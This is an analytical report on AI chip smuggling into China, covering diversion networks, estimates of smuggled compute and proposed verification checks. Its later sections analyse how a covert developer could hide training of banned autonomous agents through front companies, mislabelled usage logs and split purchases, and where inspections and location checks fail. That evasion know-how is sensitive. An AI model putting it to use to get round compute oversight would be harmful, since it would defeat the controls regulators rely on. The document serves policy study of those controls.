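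The bulk route accounts for most of the computing power in the known cases. Company-1 and Megaspeed make up about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, or nine-tenths. By contrast, C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server in the Earthmade case.

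C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, as part of much larger contracts. Closing one big cloud front might therefore cut off more computing power than closing a hundred small traders, but nobody knows how many small traders there are.

In the table, networks with more layers of intermediaries did not tend to make larger purchases. Every intermediary takes a commission and might reveal the scheme, so a buyer with one convincing front has little reason to add more. Help from insiders at the seller was common but not essential. Four of the twelve networks had or allegedly had it, and the Keelung charges describe another case.

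### Outsiders and routine checks

Outsiders seem to have exposed more of these networks than routine monitoring did. Intelligence agencies, a research firm and informants apparently exposed five of the twelve, and routine monitoring exposed three. The authorities have not said what exposed the other four, so this pattern could easily change.

Routine checks have also stopped sales and shipments. A chipmaker's review ended Zheng's order for 750 servers. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a free trade zone at the country's main airport and found 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, declared as electric components. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), officials link the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized 72 servers.

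Few people carry out such checks for the American government. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. BIS spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist think smugglers earned more than twice that from just three reported cases.

Researchers have recently started to look for evidence in AI models themselves. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had earlier looked for similar evidence in code that the Chinese company Tencent published. The code used a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that older Nvidia chips do not support, and a fast link between chips that Nvidia reserves for its data centre products. These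 features narrowed the possibilities to a few recent data centre chips, but the code alone could not show whether the chips were restricted or permitted.

Nor can a trace in a model reveal where the chips were, and a Chinese developer may have rented them lawfully abroad.

### Networks that nobody has found

Only exposed networks can be studied, and they may differ from the rest. Prosecutors have Zheng's messages and pictures of men relabelling replica servers. People who leave less evidence of this kind are less likely to appear in the table, so it does not show that two layers are normal or that smugglers are usually careless.

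The years until exposure are also misleading, because the United States restricted advanced AI chips only in October 2022, so no network smuggling them could have stayed hidden for much more than four years. Khan's network made its first big foreign sale in 1987 and kept going until 2003. If some chip networks last that long, they will not be exposed until the late 2030s.

Grunewald and Fist explain why a lack of detailed evidence doesn't prove that smuggling is rare. They point out that sellers have little incentive to ask questions, and that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Researchers could trace Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers had collected the weapons, but nobody is collecting servers from Chinese data centres for them to examine.

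### Estimating the total from diverted chips

The scale of the trade was still unknown in December 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive had testified to Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The most detailed public estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

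Epoch AI estimated the amount in two ways, from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip normally has to be diverted and then resold, so the two totals should roughly agree. For each estimate, Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from plausible ranges, and took the interval from the spread of the results.

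The diversion calculation starts with the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or the 282,000 H100-equivalents mentioned above. Epoch AI then discounts the allegations by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Company-1's servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs. It discounts them further by treating the reporting as about 80 percent accurate. Megaspeed says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected it and found no violations, as China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports.

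The last step is to divide what remains by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has become publicly known. This step affects the answer more than any other.

Suppose, for illustration, that 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. Epoch AI does not give this figure, but it is close to the result of counting half of Company-1's servers, half of Megaspeed's gap and all the smaller cases, then taking 80 percent of the sum.

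| Assumed detection rate | Total implied by 130,000 H100e of accepted cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | About 217,000 |
| 80% | About 163,000 |

The same cases can therefore support totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25 percent, based partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling. It also argues that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

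The report's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. In the illustration, using 60 percent instead of 80 raises the lowest total from 163,000 to 217,000 and does not change the highest.

The full diversion calculation gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This may be too high because the calculation applies the same detection rate to networks of every size. Dividing by 25 percent assumes that unreported networks moved three times as much as all the listed networks combined, including Company-1 and Megaspeed, which dominate the list. Many small traders could account for some of that, but another cloud front of Megaspeed's size would probably show up in customs records, which suggests that the largest networks are more likely to be detected.

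However, investigators may already know about networks that the public does not. For example, about seven months passed between BIS's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the criminal charges.

### Estimating the total from chips on sale in China

The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The inputs come largely from newspaper investigations. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

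Some users import chips themselves instead of buying from these sellers, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade and scales the result up. For example, 75 sellers with sales of 1,500 chips each would move 112,500 chips a year, which implies a total of about 137,000. A few very large sellers could raise the average well above 1,500. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in a few months of 2025.

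This calculation gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion results because indictments include specific quantities.

The combined median, 660,000, is closer to the resale figure because both sets of results include some extremely high values, and averaging pulls the median up towards them. Averaging also narrows the interval, but this is fully justified only if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated. Both calculations use some of the same news reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

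### Other estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they thought there was an even chance that more than 12,500 would be smuggled that year if smugglers made a concerted effort.

As a separate check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock some sellers claimed to hold implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. They treat these figures mainly as evidence that a market exists, since some listings are probably fake and large sales are unlikely to be advertised.

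Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents. Its own estimate for the same year is higher, at 159,000, mainly because it thinks smugglers handled a larger share of newer chips. For 2024 and 2025 together, it cites a ChinaTalk figure of 452,000. These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted its resale calculation from the CNAS model.

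The Financial Times drew on more direct evidence from sales contracts, company documents and people with knowledge of the deals. It found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in spring 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips. The $1 billion is in black-market prices, which can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so it isn't comparable with the values in most indictments.

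Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense. Hsu's guilty plea a few months later confirmed that diversion had happened, but did not establish its scale.

### A $3.2 billion gap in the trade data

Researchers can use customs records to look for smuggling without relying on known cases. Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

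Smuggling would explain the gap well. Selling export-controlled American chips is not illegal in China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to lie about them, while an exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason. If the 30 servers that customs officers found had left as "electric components", Malaysia would not have counted them as servers. If all $3.2 billion were smuggled servers with the same mix of chips as Company-1's, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these would probably already be in Epoch AI's list of cases.

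Honest trade can also produce a gap like this. Malaysia may record a server shipped to Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong, while China may record it as an import from Malaysia if it later enters mainland China. Malaysia may not count goods that only pass through a free trade zone as exports. Some of the servers may also have held ordinary processors or H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia could sell to China without a special licence until April 2025.

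Official trade figures for chips can be far off even when nobody is hiding anything. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States imports about 15 percent of the world's chips, but its share in the trade data is 3 percent.

A month-by-month comparison could help to separate these explanations. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips on 14 July 2025 (SpaceDaily, *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips*, 2025). This gave exporters a new reason to misdescribe their goods, so a gap that widened after that date would point towards smuggling.

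### Whether leaks make the controls futile

Gupta and colleagues argue that hardware controls are futile because Chinese companies still obtain restricted chips and also get more out of permitted ones. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent trained on H20 chips. Each piece of text passes through only part of the model, and Tencent did much of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers, which can make training up to two and a half times faster.

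Black-market prices and delivery times also support this view. Grunewald and Fist, who favour stronger enforcement, report that smuggled chips in 2024 did not cost much more than chips sold legally in the United States and usually arrived within weeks. If the controls had made chips very scarce in China, prices should have been much higher.

The argument about efficiency is weaker than it looks, because American developers can use the same methods on better chips. Chinese manufacturers cannot make up the difference. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even with very rapid growth, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 figure at less than 4 percent.

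Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that smuggling does not meet their needs. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when BIS began to consider such sales case by case. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit operations, so the orders represent roughly three times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in two years.

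Both those who consider smuggling minor and those who consider it serious can cite Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. It is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which fits Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But it is also roughly a third of China's computing power according to Epoch AI, or nearer a quarter using ChinaTalk's larger estimate of the Chinese total. The share is probably almost half when remotely used chips are included, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

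The Chinese share is more relevant to a policy aimed at China. It suggests that many chips get past the controls, but that the controls still leave Chinese developers with far fewer chips than they want to buy. The controls are much less reliable at keeping chips from one particular buyer. The 660,000 H100-equivalents are comparable to the total held by xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025, and a military institute or a single secret project could need only a small fraction of that.

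## Finding a hidden buyer under a ban on autonomous agents

A secret project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1.5 percent of the computing power that smugglers are estimated to have brought into China by the end of 2025. A project in the United States might not have to smuggle anything. If a law allowed AI tools but banned autonomous general agents, a covert developer in Texas could order chips in its own name, pay from an American bank account and install them at the address on the invoice. Everything it told the seller could be true, including that it makes AI software.

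### What changes when the goods are lawful

Smugglers usually left evidence because they had to get goods to a forbidden destination. ALX shipped to firms that had not paid, Hsu's export papers misdescribed his chips, and the group behind Company-1 allegedly needed replicas because the real servers were no longer there. The Texan developer can leave its chips where they are, so it files no export papers and has no reason to pay a smuggler's mark-up.

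A firm that sells translation software might justify 2,000 chips but not 10,000, so it might use a front company to buy the rest. Both purchases would still be domestic and lawful.

Investigators can infer little about a buyer's purpose from the chips. Iran's pressure gauges were suspicious because few buyers outside enrichment needed so many, but thousands of companies want AI accelerators. A developer typically trains a general model and then adapts it, so most of the work on a coding assistant and on an autonomous agent can be identical. The difference may come late, when the developer trains the model on long tasks or connects it to a program that lets it keep acting without a person's approval.

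### What purchase records leave open

Invoices and a register of chip owners can show that a company holds 10,000 chips, but not what it trains on them. Usage totals don't show this either. Avellar and Grunewald's formula for the computing a customer has used multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used and the seconds they ran. For 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of a peak of about 10^15 operations per second (at 16-bit precision), this gives roughly 3 × 10^25 operations, whether the chips were used for a weather model or an agent.

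A company's total computing capacity is more useful to an inspector if the company has to account for how it was used. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared projects used only 13 million, the inspector can ask about the other 8.6 million. But honest developers also have gaps, because machines fail or sit idle and researchers run small experiments without writing them up. A dishonest developer could record an agent's training as training for a tool. Somebody would have to examine the logs, code or model to catch that.

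Other purchases are better evidence of what a buyer intends to build. A company that orders practice environments in which a model runs an office for weeks, and hires specialists in autonomous agents, is probably building an agent rather than a permitted tool such as a translator. But makers of permitted tools buy some of the same things, since a coding assistant also works through many steps.

### Ten checks and the cases they fit

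Avellar and Grunewald assess ten checks that they think the US government, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They consider three adversaries: well-resourced buyers linked to a state, companies that buy through shells, and brokers that exist to divert goods. They rate a check "high" if it is hard for any of these adversaries to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated actor could evade it, and "low" if an actor with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than test results.

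The table applies the checks to the exposed cases, taking prosecutors' allegations as true.

| Check | Rating | Would probably have exposed | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | ALX, which shipped to freight forwarders instead of its declared customers | Company-1, whose papers fitted the journey as far as the customer |
| On-site inspection | High | Company-1, if inspectors switched machines on | The Malaysian shell company that kept its chips in place for Nvidia's visit |
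| Fixed cameras | Medium | The same shell company, when the chips left | Tencent's rental, because the chips stayed put |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Aperia, if it had already sold the servers | Company-1's replicas, if nobody asked to see them running |
| Random return request | High | Company-1, whose real servers were in China | Tencent's rental |
| Location from signal delay | High | Company-1's servers, once they were running in China | The dies in Huawei's processors |
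| Ownership check | Medium | Li Fangwei's renamed companies | Earthmade, whose owner was no secret |
| Audit of the seller's checks | Medium | Lenovo's sale to Hao Global, a shell with no recent business | MKS Shanghai, which kept two sets of books |
| Line-of-business check | Low | Janford, if its supplier had been honest | Megaspeed, a cloud company buying servers |
| Cloud capacity audit | Medium | Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's machines | Hao Global, which shipped its chips |

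The first six checks establish where chips are, and the next two concern who is buying them. The Texan developer could pass all eight by telling the truth. Only the line-of-business check and the cloud audit cover how the chips are used, and neither would show what a model can do.

Avellar and Grunewald say the line-of-business check would likely fail against a sophisticated buyer, who could set up or acquire a company with a plausible need for chips, or might already own one. The cloud audit could show that a supposed maker of translation software was using 10,000 chips, but it would not cover machines the developer owned. A cloud customer could also split its work among several providers, so the researchers suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

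### Inspections, return requests and signal delay

The alleged deception at Company-1 influenced the advice on inspections. According to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking visitors' and hosts' credentials against a list submitted beforehand, testing that equipment works, and looking for tampered stickers. An inspector also needs a record of what should be there. Even without one, it may be obvious that a building could not hold the chips a company has bought.

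More fundamentally, inspections of declared sites can miss work done elsewhere. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared. The agency later began to use a broader range of information about each country. An AI inspectorate could likewise miss a banned agent if the developer opened its declared data centre to inspectors and trained the agent somewhere else.

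A regulator can check on chips without sending an inspector by making random return requests. It picks a serial number from a register and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Removing a chip is fairly routine. One study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults.

A few requests are enough to test for large-scale diversion. Nvidia's catalogue left 37 percent of Megaspeed's imported GPUs unaccounted for. If those chips were really missing, ten requests for randomly chosen chips would have had about a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.63^10). If only 5 percent were missing, the chance would have been 40 percent, and a regulator would have needed 59 requests to raise it to 95 percent. The method depends on a complete register, which is difficult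 to maintain when foreign companies resell chips.

Measuring signal delay can locate a chip more cheaply. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 km away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

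In practice, honest replies vary in speed because they pass through the operator's computer and ordinary internet equipment. The verifier has to allow for slow ones, and a smuggler can use that allowance to hide a move. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each extra millisecond conceals roughly 100 km of fibre. An allowance of ten milliseconds could hide a move of 1,000 km, more than the distance from Bangkok to China's southern border.

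The proposed solution puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that replies bypass the operator's equipment. In simulations, the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away, while ordinary 5G did so only at 2,000 km. The simulations used one device on an otherwise empty network. The method would also need newly designed chips.

The "high" rating for signal delay seems generous. Avellar and Grunewald note that an adversary could use faster private fibre to fake a location, or take over one of the servers that measure the delay. The method also works only after somebody has installed and connected the chip. A regulator with a register of chips could treat a long silence from one as a warning, but some silent chips would be unused spares.

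### Seventy-nine small fronts

Janford's alleged exports came to about 126 H100-equivalents. A buyer who wanted 10,000 would need about 79 fronts that each bought that many, or one large front that bought all 10,000, which is about 7 percent of the 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Super Micro case.

Suppose each small front has a 5 percent chance of exposure, independent of the others. The chance that all 79 escape is 0.95^79, or about 1.7 percent, and on average investigators would find about four. A buyer who cared only about avoiding any exposure would do better with one large front, unless that front's risk of exposure was above 98 percent. This may help explain why the largest alleged orders went through companies that looked like real cloud businesses.

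The 5 percent chance of detecting each front is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. All 79 fronts would escape detection 45 percent of the time if the chance were 1 percent, but almost never if it were 10 percent.

The assumption that the fronts' risks are independent is even harder to defend, because fronts may share a broker or tell sellers the same story, and a change in enforcement affects all of them. The next table keeps the average risk at 5 percent per front and changes only how the risks are linked.

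| How the fronts' risks are linked | Chance that all 79 escape |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.7% |
| Eight brokers run about ten fronts each, and each broker's fronts are exposed or missed together | 66% |
| There is an even chance that investigators are looking for such fronts, with a 10% risk per front if they are and none if they are not | 50% |
| All 79 are exposed or missed together | 95% |

Such links make the buyer much more likely to lose no fronts, but they also increase the number lost if any are exposed. With eight brokers, the buyer loses none about two-thirds of the time and otherwise loses at least ten at once.

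A different kind of link helps investigators, because evidence from any one front leads to the rest. If the fronts take independent risks, the chance that investigators catch none of them stays at 1.7 percent, but the usual loss rises from four fronts to all 79. The phones seized from ALX's managers and the addresses shared by Li Fangwei's companies suggest that such evidence is common. Real networks probably have both kinds of link, so the 1.7 percent should not reassure a regulator.

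Investigators may also find a front without identifying the buyer behind it. Prosecutors have not publicly named the final users in the Janford, ALX or Earthmade cases. If one exposure in four led to the hidden buyer, and the risks were independent, the buyer would remain unidentified 37 percent of the time. A buyer that lost four fronts would lose about 500 H100-equivalents, which it could cover by ordering a little extra.

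If the chips were all H100s in servers of eight, they would draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. Training one large model works best on closely connected chips, so the chips from all 79 purchases would probably end up in one building, and the local power company would see a single large customer. Training for agents may be easier to split between sites than training for other models, because much of it consists of practice attempts that can run separately.

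### Checking what a data centre is doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) deals more directly with what chips are used for. It describes six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to check a developer's declared work without revealing its secrets. Much of the technology has yet to be built or properly tested.

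If their failures were independent, six layers that each missed half of all violations would together miss fewer than 2 percent. This calculation needs the same scepticism as the one for the 79 fronts, because the failures may not be independent. A government that could corrupt the chips' security features might also be able to tamper with the attached devices, though it probably couldn't silence every employee.

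Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, examine ten methods for detecting unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and financial intelligence, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others require access for inspectors or special rules for hardware. The first group is good at finding a secret building but much less useful for finding a secret project inside a known one, where the Texan developer would most likely put it.

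In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the race to superhuman AI, published a draft treaty. The treaty would restrict AI training mainly by scale and require clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to operate in monitored facilities. A purchase like Janford's would be almost eight times that limit, so small fronts would offer a hidden buyer little protection.

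A limit on scale is easier to verify than a distinction between tools and agents, because inspectors can count chips and measure computing. But it would restrict large tools that a ban on agents is supposed to allow, and it could miss an agent built from an existing model with little computing. A workable ban would probably use scale to decide whom to inspect, and tests and training logs to decide whether a system is an agent.

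### American law and policy in December 2026

Current American policy concentrates on keeping chips from China. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened with concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

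The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require ways to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the approved version, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose from several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic inspections need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because Company-1's group allegedly had time to prepare its replicas before the government's inspection.

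Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. Nvidia has been developing its own location software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

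Scott agreed on 3 December to add the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his approval was the last one needed. One of the other bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and would cover remote access. The other concerns chipmaking equipment.

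These measures would barely affect the developer in Texas. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them. The November 2026 licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries exempts companies with an American parent. These limits make sense if the worry is China, but they leave a covert American developer among the least-checked buyers.

A ban on agents could copy one feature of the November rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the control on remote access also applies when the use of the chips changes after export, even if their new holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions. A lawful tool company could likewise decide to build an agent long after buying its chips,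 so a check at the time of sale would not be enough.

Money is another constraint. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully cover what the agency needs. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors. No such system exists yet, and it would need rules on who chooses the auditor, because the Company-1 allegations involve a "friendly" one.

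Nvidia has become more willing to acknowledge chip smuggling. In 2025 the company said there was no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang has since told Scott that, regrettably, he believes people are smuggling computers that contain Nvidia's chips. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with export controls, and CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) previewed his position that the company did not knowingly sell advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China.

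Two days before the hearing, Huang told House investigators that he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He repeatedly referred compliance questions to Nvidia's general counsel. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the committee's Republican majority. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. That relationship is another reason for someone outside Nvidia to check its customers.

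Nvidia now requires certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nick Patience, a commentator who watched the hearing, writes that the software tracks more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. Software is a weaker safeguard than a check built into the chip because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, an operator can disable or remove it, though under a compulsory scheme its disappearance would at least raise questions.

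### Privacy and small buyers

Any check sensitive enough to find small fronts will also flag many honest buyers. A university laboratory with 16 servers has about as much computing power as Janford allegedly exported. Suppose 10,000 small buyers include 79 fronts, and a check flags half of the fronts but only 2 percent of the honest buyers. It would flag about 40 fronts and 198 honest buyers, so about five in six investigations would be of honest buyers. An investigation might cause a laboratory to miss a research deadline, while a large cloud company can assign lawyers to handle it.

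Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting some checks to customers above a threshold. This spares small buyers, but a hidden buyer could avoid the checks by staying below the threshold. If registration began at roughly 760 H100-equivalents, the threshold in the November rule on remote access, 14 companies just below it could together hold more than 10,000. They also suggest that a threshold might rise with the world's production of computing power. That would keep the paperwork manageable, but it suits a ban on agents poorly because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

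The country-wide licence requirement could also raise the costs of Thai data centres and give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators there, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Random return requests would be fairer in this respect, since a Thai company could show that it still had its chips.

The checks also differ in how much they reveal. A location signal shows roughly where a chip is, which many companies could disclose without much harm. A cloud audit lists how much computing each customer used, so a competitor who saw it could guess when a start-up was training a new model. If providers shared these records, they could more easily spot purchases split among them, but providers often compete with their own customers. An independent auditor could compare the records and pass on only suspicious totals.

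Checks that can disable a chip carry a larger risk. In the 5G system, a chip may compute only while it holds a short-lived permit, which it renews by passing a location test. A compliant chip would fail about one test in a thousand and pause until it passed the next. But whoever issued the permits could stop a customer's computing by withholding them, even if the customer had broken no rule.
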